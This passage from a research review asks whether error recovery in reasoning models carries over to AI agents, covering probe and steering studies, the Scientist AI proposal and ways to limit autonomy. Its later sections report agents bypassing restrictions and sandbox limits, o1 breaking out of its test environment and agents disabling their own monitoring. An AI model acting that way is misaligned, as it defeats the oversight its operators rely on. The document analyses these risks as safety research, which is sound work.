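The results for the distilled Llama model fit with those of Ward and colleagues, who used the same pair of base and distilled models. Steering could not make the base model backtrack in one study or reason like the distilled model in the other. Imitation may have taught the distilled model a new response to a representation the base model already had. If RL mostly teaches timing, it is unclear whether an agent that has learned to check a doubtful equation also checks a doubtful tool result.

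### A checking mechanism small enough to disable

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that carry out a check. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown with the recipe used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model learned to write one attempt after another and mark each as wrong (for example, "not 28") or right ("this works"), so the researchers could examine it exactly when it judged an attempt.

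They focused on attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model reached the right total, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Disabling all 33, or just three of them, almost always stopped the model from recognising its correct solutions, so it kept searching.

Checking was less localised in other models. In the base model, the same three heads had a weaker effect, which suggests that RL had concentrated an existing mechanism. When the researchers disabled 351 heads in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the model usually marked a correct solution as wrong at first, but then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. It seems to have had another way to check.

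In Countdown, a check only has to compare a total with a number in the prompt. An agent could use similar heads to compare a tool's output with a stated requirement. But that would not help if the agent misunderstood the requirement, as the coding agents in FeatureArc often did.

### Backtracking without words

Some models reason by repeating internal calculations instead of writing text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same layers many times. Researchers can read the answer it would give after each pass. Asked how starfish are classified, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

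Cui and Ye counted a backtrack when the model favoured one answer for at least three passes, then favoured another for at least three passes and finished with it. The model backtracked in 32% of cases on a set of 260 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. Only 52% of backtracks ended at the right answer.

A model can therefore change its answer without writing anything like "wait". But a change in the leading answer doesn't prove that the model detected an error, because later passes may simply add information that favours a different option.

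### Error signals and steering in tool use

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect faulty tool calls in 18 models, using 750 requests for each. The probes had AUROC scores above 0.8 for most of the models they analysed. The faulty calls included some with a plausible but wrong value, which ordinary software checks would miss. They also trained probes on some kinds of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as invented tool names. Many of these probes still scored above 0.75, and results were better in larger models.

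These probes seem to detect something broader than one kind of mistake. However, each test involved a single call, and the probe read the activations at the end of that call, before any tool had run. The study doesn't show whether the models use the signal, or whether it would persist over many later steps and help an agent return to the error.

Researchers can change whether a model calls a tool by steering its activations. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) compared requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers computed a direction from the difference in activations, then added or removed it during customer service runs from τ²-bench without recalculating it. Adding it produced a tool call at 70.0% of the points where the model would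 have replied in text, and removing it suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

This is good evidence that a direction found in simple prompts can control decisions in long agent runs. But the direction controls whether the model acts, not whether it corrects an action, since an agent calls a tool both when it repeats a broken command and when it fixes one.

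The directions may also differ from tool to tool. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered five models' use of code, web search and questions to the user, and found largely distinct internal signatures for the three. But Gong and colleagues' direction, derived from coding requests, also controlled calls to web search, database and email tools. The two studies examined different models and different points in the text, so models could have both a general decision to act and separate signals for each tool.

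### A gain that conceals damage

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) checked what happened to each decision they steered. The model could call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or decline. For example, if a user wants to search for flights without giving a departure point, the model should ask for one. A probe flagged decisions that looked wrong, and a steering vector then pushed the model towards the action that would correct that kind of error.

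In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, this produced 55 more correct decisions overall. The full results were less encouraging:

| Decisions the steering touched | Became or stayed right | Moved to a different error | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong decisions | 107 | 46 | 47 kept the original error |
| 93 right decisions | 41 | not applicable | 52 became wrong |

The gain of 55 is the 107 repairs minus the 52 decisions the steering broke. Those 52 were 20% of the decisions the model had originally got right. In an agent run of 1,000 steps with ten errors, steering that broke correct steps at that rate would spoil about 195 of them, while repairing at most ten.

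Other models gave different results. In Qwen3-8B, the steering corrected 38 of 87 errors and broke no correct decisions, though it was applied to only six. In Mistral-7B, the chosen vector produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, but random vectors produced an average net gain of 29, so the gain of 12 is not evidence that the researchers had found the right direction. Li and Li also found that the layers where a probe detected errors well were not always good layers for correcting them.

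### Why the two bodies of evidence do not yet meet

The studies of written reasoning examine what a model does after it writes something doubtful. The studies of tool use mostly examine the decision to make a call, or the quality of a call before it runs. Neither group examines whether and how an agent recognises from a tool result that an earlier action went wrong.

The models also differ, and each develops its own internal coordinates during training. Researchers therefore can't directly compare Ward and colleagues' direction from a distilled Llama model with a tool-call direction from Qwen. Even within one model, directions from different layers may not be comparable.

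Qwen3-8B is a natural place to start because researchers have studied both tool calls and written reasoning in it. Gong and colleagues found their tool-call direction in this model with thinking turned off. In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a direction linked to checking and backtracking in the model's written reasoning. Neither group applied the second direction to an agent that had just made a mistake.

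### A direct test

The test would look for a direction that causes correction in maths and then apply it in agent runs. It would have five steps:

1. **Collect matched maths states.** Plant an error in some copies of a correct solution and leave others unchanged. Record the activations just before the model corrects a planted error, and at the same position in the unchanged copies.
2. **Extract a correction direction.** Subtract one average from the other, then confirm on new problems that adding the direction increases correction and removing it reduces correction.
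3. **Prepare matched agent states.** Save an agent's state in the middle of a task, and make one copy with an error and one without. Use both loud and quiet errors.
4. **Intervene.** Continue each copy several times with the direction added, with it removed, with random directions of the same size, and with no change.
5. **Reverse the transfer.** Extract a second direction from agent runs and apply it to maths.

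The first step needs particular care because a solution that contains an error also differs from a correct one in its numbers and wording. Hu and colleagues found that simple reflection directions overlap heavily with activity common to all reasoning, so they removed the shared part. With the resulting direction, they reduced the thinking tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH-500 by 21.8%, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. If researchers leave the shared part in, removing a "correction" direction might make an agent reason worse in general, and they could mistake that for a loss of error correction.

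In the agent runs, researchers would separately measure how often the agent notices errors, repairs them and damages correct work. They would use the copies without an error to count false alarms and spoiled work. If adding the direction made the agent investigate 30% more of its errors but also 30% more of its correct steps, it would have made the agent more doubtful without making it better at telling errors from correct steps.

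The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. Li and Li used 59 in some tests, so a chosen direction that was no better than a random one would have a one in 60 chance of beating them all. Researchers should also try changes of several sizes, because small changes tend to grow in later layers. In one model, Hu and colleagues found such growth for 43 of the 44 layers they tested.

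A limited literature search in December 2026 found no study that ran this test. The closest match by name was *Verify then Steer* (2026), which studies agents that follow directions through a building or other space. It "steers" a failed run by deleting the oldest part of the agent's record of what it has seen. Deleting a fifth of the record rescued 5 of 100 failed runs, and deleting all of it rescued 28. These results are further evidence that a misleading history can prevent recovery, but the method changes the agent's context rather than its activations.

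### A shared signal with separate decisions

A model might have one general internal signal for errors but learn separately, in each setting, how to respond to it. Training on maths would teach it to backtrack when the signal appears in a derivation, and training as an agent would teach it to reopen a file or undo an edit. A model trained only on maths could then detect an error internally during an agent task and still not correct it.

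Several findings fit this account. Ward and colleagues found a representation in both a base model and its distilled version, but only the distilled version responded to it by backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that RL mainly teaches timing, and Zhang and colleagues found that models carry information about correctness that they don't fully use. The account could also explain why agents sometimes acknowledge an error and continue anyway.

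It is less certain that the signal itself is general. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of problem worked on another. The table shows AUROC scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Probe trained on | Tested on school maths | Tested on harder maths | Tested on logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Harder maths | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
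| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on logic puzzles worked fairly well on maths, so the two kinds of problem share some information. The maths probes did poorly on the puzzles, but even the probe trained on puzzles scored only 0.67 on them, so there was less for any probe to detect. A signal that weakens this much between two kinds of written problem may weaken further between a derivation and a software repository.

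Task difficulty would also be a confound in agent runs. A maths probe might predict failure in an agent run only because both tasks look hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) helps address this by reading a model's activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, keeping all runs of the same task together when splitting the data for training and testing, and comparing the probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. A test of the shared signal should also compare right and wrong actions within the same task.

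The four versions of one model described earlier could then separate the possible explanations. Researchers would strengthen the error signal found in maths and see whether the model corrected more of its errors:

| Where researchers strengthen the signal | One shared mechanism | Shared signal, separate decisions | Separate signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, after reasoning RL only | More correction | More correction | More correction |
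| Agent run, after reasoning RL only | More correction | Little change | Little change |
| Agent run, after both kinds of RL | More correction | More correction | Little change |

The second and third rows show why the choice of model matters. A finished model such as Qwen3-8B has already been trained in both reasoning and tool use. If a direction from maths improved its recovery as an agent, reasoning and agent tasks could not rely on entirely separate signals, but the model could have learned to act on the shared signal during agent training. Only the version trained with reasoning RL alone could show that the decision to act had also carried over.

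Reasoning training might help agents even if the decision to act on an error did not carry over. Zhang and colleagues' probes worked much better on a reasoning model than on an instruct model of the same size, so training in long reasoning may make the error signal clearer. If so, it would complement agentic RL that teaches agents to act on that signal. Suppose reasoning training doubles the share of quiet errors that register in a model's activations, from 30% to 60%. An agent that acts on a tenth of those errors would notice three percentage points more of all quiet errors, while one that agentic RL had taught to act on half of them would notice 15 points more.

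## Deciding whether reasoning can be advanced without autonomy

If agents learn to act on their own error signals mainly through agentic RL, a developer could leave that training out and aim for a model that reasons well but can't work alone for long. Such a model could find the gap in a proof, suggest why an experiment failed or look for flaws in another model's code, while people ran the experiments and changed the code. Scientists and safety researchers would keep much of the benefit of better reasoning. Many safety researchers most fear outcomes such as an AI system copying itself to other computers or evading attempts to shut it down. These would probably require the system to take a long series of actions and recover from early mistakes.

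### Scientist AI

The best-developed plan of this kind is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of actions available), each a matter of degree. They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most escapes. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities. For systems that remain agents, they list weaker limits, including narrow expertise, fewer permitted actions and planning only over short periods.

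*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal design. Its core is a Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI* by LawZero, which is developing the system, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The training data separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from things people have said. If a newspaper prints a claim, the data record only that the newspaper printed it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people and picking up their goals.

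Training must also never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. This rules out agentic RL. It is less clear whether it rules out the simplest form of reasoning RL, because nothing the model writes can change the correct answer to a maths problem. Bengio and colleagues propose a different source of reasoning, an Explainer that suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, so checking is built into the design.

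Any agency the system needs would come from a scaffold, which is ordinary code that people can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the system compares the predicted risks with fixed limits before allowing it. The same check applies to answers. LawZero imagines a user asking whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the system declines to answer.

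Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group untrained Predictors by how well each fits the data, and define R as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because training never rewards that pattern. The proof relies on both being small, but they have no finished system in which to measure either.

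The proof also doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor. According to the 2025 proposal, a user could create one by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. If the user also asked after each action whether anything had gone wrong, an accurate Predictor would detect mistakes, and the user's code could then restore a saved copy. Scientist AI is therefore better protection against a model developing its own goals than against people turning it into an agent.

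### How sharp the line between agents and other systems is

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that the proposal separates agents from non-agents too sharply. It treats a chess program as goal-directed because the program prefers winning to losing, but doesn't treat an ordinary classifier that way. The commenter pointed out that a classifier trained to rate chess moves would become a chess player, with no change to the model, as soon as someone used its top-rated move.

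Another participant replied that agency lies on a spectrum and that the training method still matters. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over long periods and lets the system interact closely with the world. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would be at one extreme, and a system scored only on its immediate outputs would be at the other. Reasoning RL on maths problems is well below agentic RL on this scale, because its reward comes after a single answer and the model changes nothing outside its own text.

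This reply is persuasive about the direction of the effect but doesn't show its size. A less agentic method may also need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra training could bring back some of the agency the method was supposed to avoid.

Bengio, the leading advocate of separating reasoning from agency, links the two in today's systems. His conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* attributes the rapid growth of agents' abilities partly to "system 2 cognition", meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. That is close to the argument's conclusion, although the summary of the talk doesn't mention error correction. His Scientist AI proposal would train reasoning differently, so it doesn't depend on current reasoning training leaving autonomy unchanged.

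### Why tools might turn into agents

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this kind of restraint will be hard to sustain. A tool AI only provides information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI acts. Gwern expects agents to win because they are more profitable and more intelligent.

Autonomous AI systems are more profitable because people slow AI down. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. As the AI improves, the person also becomes less able to check it. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves, but later they lost games by overruling better programs or clicking on the wrong square.

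Agents may be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. They can look for informative examples, use more computation on the hard parts of a problem and run experiments. They also encounter situations that are missing from human data because experts avoid the worst mistakes. Ross's car went off the road because its data had this gap. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

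*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, because it is one of its owner's most capable resources. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One incident can't show that reasoning RL taught the model to get round obstacles like this.

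Gwern's technical argument supports some kinds of agency better than others. Choosing a training example and spending longer on a hard problem are both actions in Gwern's sense, but neither requires a system to run unattended for days. A developer could accept that these small choices make a model more intelligent and still limit its time horizon.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can gather information without its Predictor becoming an agent. The scaffold could search databases or run simulations and give the results to the Predictor as evidence. If the system learned which tools to use, training would reward it only for making predictions more accurate. But they leave the design of a full agent to future work, so nobody knows whether such a system could compete with ordinary agents.

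The economic argument depends on the kind of work. If a laboratory experiment takes a week and approving the next one takes a person an hour, removing the person saves less than 1% of the time. If a coding agent finishes in ten minutes and the review takes an hour, removing the review makes the work seven times as fast. So keeping people involved may delay laboratory science only slightly, but software much more. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

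### What withholding agentic RL would achieve

How much a developer gains by withholding agentic RL depends on how much error recovery comes from reasoning training. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. It repairs 20% of its mistakes before any RL and 60% after both reasoning RL and agentic RL. At the 60% rate, its 50% horizon is 173 steps. The table applies the horizon formula to the same agent with only reasoning RL. The recovery rates are invented.

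| Relation between recovery and reasoning | Mistakes repaired after reasoning RL alone | 50% horizon | Reduction from withholding agentic RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 60% | 173 steps | None |
| Partly shared | 40% | 116 steps | One third |
| Separate | 20% | 87 steps | One half |

**If agents recover from errors using only the skills that reasoning models use to correct themselves,** withholding agentic RL won't limit recovery. The model may still use tools poorly, but an outsider could fix that with a good harness and some examples of correct tool calls. The developer would instead have to restrict access to the model or limit its reasoning.

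**If recovery is partly shared,** the developer gains something, but outsiders can supply some of the missing ability. Suppose the model notices its mistakes and thinks of better approaches, but is bad at undoing its actions. A harness could copy every file before each action and let the model restore the copies with one command. That would help if the model broke a program, but not if it sent an email to the wrong person.

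Outsiders who can train the model could go further. Lv and colleagues taught an agent to recover from mistakes by adding failures to the runs it imitated, and Dong and colleagues did so on a larger scale with an open 8-billion-parameter model. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how to use agentic RL in text environments, covering the choice of environment, the rewards and the mix of imitation and RL. A developer can prevent such training by keeping the model on its own servers, but not after publicly releasing the weights.

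Further results from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* suggest what a harness could restore without training. On command-line tasks, the researchers measured how unlikely each action was under the original model. The average was 12.2 for the trained model's actions and 10.3 for the original model's own (higher means less likely), and the ranges overlapped heavily. But the trained model was far more likely than the original to produce one of the trained model's successful runs in full. Agentic RL seems to have taught the model to combine steps it could already take.

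A harness might achieve some of this by sampling several possible actions from the model at each step and choosing the best, if it had a way to identify the best one. Repeating the whole task would probably not be enough, because the trained model kept outperforming the other model as both got more attempts.

**If recovery is separate from reasoning,** withholding agentic RL has its greatest effect, and a simple harness would restore little of the missing ability to recover. An outsider could still have a weaker agent that is good at recovery carry out the task and consult the strong reasoning model about difficult steps. Keeping the reasoning model on the developer's servers would not prevent this, since the outsider would only need to send it questions.

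Even complete separation would not keep autonomy constant, because better reasoning can also prevent mistakes. If it reduced the agent's mistakes from 1% of steps to 0.25%, the agent would have a horizon of 347 steps, twice that of the agent in the table with both kinds of training, while still repairing only 20% of its mistakes. A developer who wants to limit autonomy therefore has to measure the time horizon as well as recovery.

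The training studies are the clearest evidence that reasoning models and agents don't correct mistakes in entirely the same way, because agentic RL still improved recovery in a model that had already learned to reason. Withholding agentic RL would therefore probably leave a model somewhat worse at recovering from errors, at least until others added that training.

### Comparing the ways to hold autonomy back

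Developers can also limit how people use a model, or make it harder for others to copy its skills.

| Measure | What it assumes | What it costs | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding agentic RL | Recovery needs practice with tools, and outsiders can't supply it | Less useful agents that leave more of their mistakes unrepaired | A version with only reasoning RL recovers from planted errors almost as well as one with both kinds of RL |
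| Limiting tools or turns | Harmful tasks need more than the limit allows, and users can't join short runs together | Long legitimate tasks become harder, and agents have less time for repairs | Users finish long tasks by carrying files and notes from one run to the next |
| Human checks between stages | Reviewers can find errors that the agent missed | Time and skilled staff | Reviewers approve nearly everything, including errors planted to test them |
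| Withholding reasoning traces (chains of thought) | Other developers need them to teach backtracking | Users and outside researchers lose evidence about how the model reached its answer | Competing models learn to backtrack just as well without them |

Limiting an agent's turns makes recovery less useful, since most of the gains from agentic RL disappeared when agents had only a quarter of their usual turns. Better training may make turn limits a weaker safeguard. In the grid game FrozenLake, accurate rewards for each move made agents much more reliable under tight limits. Similar methods did not help with tool calls, where there was no exact way to score a single step. Turn limits can also cause accidents if they stop an agent halfway through a repair.

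Human checks are most useful at the end of a stage, because agents rarely find the errors that remain when a stage is finished. But reviewers need evidence from outside the agent's own tests, because those tests often contain the same misunderstandings as its work. Gwern warns that people who supervise a capable system can lose their skills and end up approving whatever it proposes. A developer can check for this problem by occasionally planting a known error and recording whether the reviewer finds it.

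Withholding a model's reasoning traces would slow down others who want to distil its backtracking, but it wouldn't stop them from learning from open models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose chains of thought anyone can collect. Withholding traces is therefore most useful to a developer whose model corrects itself much better than any open model does.

Developers can adjust limits on tools and turns for each user, and tighten them if something goes wrong. But once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer enforce those limits or require human checks. Withholding agentic RL still limits a released model, but only until someone else does that training. A developer that wants lasting control over autonomy therefore has a strong reason to keep the weights private.

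### When error recovery makes agents safer, and when it doesn't

Withholding the ability to recover from errors could make some accidents more likely. If people build agents from strong reasoning models anyway, an agent that can't repair its mistakes may leave a database half changed or a security setting switched off. An agent that reports having edited the wrong file also shows its reviewer where to look.

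Recovery training can increase the harm from irreversible mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* warns that the quality of individual actions may fall even as agents complete more tasks, which matters when they handle money or databases. Suppose one in 20 of an agent's mistakes is irreversible. Before training, it makes ten mistakes in 1,000 steps and repairs none. After training, it makes 12 and repairs 90% of the reversible ones. Lasting mistakes fall from ten to fewer than two, but the number of irreversible ones rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on average. This is clearly an improvement for an agent that only edits files with backups, but it may not be for one that transfers money.

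Persistence also creates a risk when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. An agent may receive similar error messages when a server is down and when it lacks permission to use the server. In both cases it has to find another route to finish the task, and a reward based only on the outcome doesn't distinguish between them. Training that teaches an agent to work around faults can therefore also teach it to work around restrictions.

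OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the persistence that helps models solve difficult problems also gives them more opportunity to do things nobody wanted. During restricted internal use of one long-running model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* attributes the behaviour to training the model not to give up, even when it met the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described later cases of agents weakening their own monitoring as possible "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

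These cases don't show that better error recovery caused the behaviour. An agent can be persistent without being good at finding its mistakes, and a well-designed agent could treat a forbidden action as an error and reverse it. So the safety of recovery training depends partly on what the agent learns to count as an error.

Developers can also teach agents when to stop, as Lv and colleagues did by adding unsolvable failures to the training runs. Similar examples could teach an agent to ask for permission when it reaches a restriction. Tests of recovery should include restrictions as well as ordinary faults, and should count bypassing a restriction as a failure even if the agent completes its task.

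### What developers do now

Leading developers currently train reasoning and autonomy together. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that a general-purpose model it designed to work alone for very long periods disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Supporters of separating reasoning from autonomy hope to get this kind of scientific result without autonomy. The result doesn't show that the model needed long autonomy to find the proof, but it gives developers little commercial reason to remove that autonomy.

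When problems appeared, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model. Before restoring limited access, it created new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control. These changes were meant to make autonomy safer, whereas a policy of separating reasoning from autonomy would have removed some of the model's autonomy.

Separating reasoning from autonomy would therefore require leading developers to change how they train their models. Withholding agentic RL would be the smaller change, since they could keep their existing models and reasoning training. Adopting Scientist AI would mean replacing most of the training process with methods that nobody has yet shown to work at the scale of leading models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and test Scientist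 AI's core components at scale.
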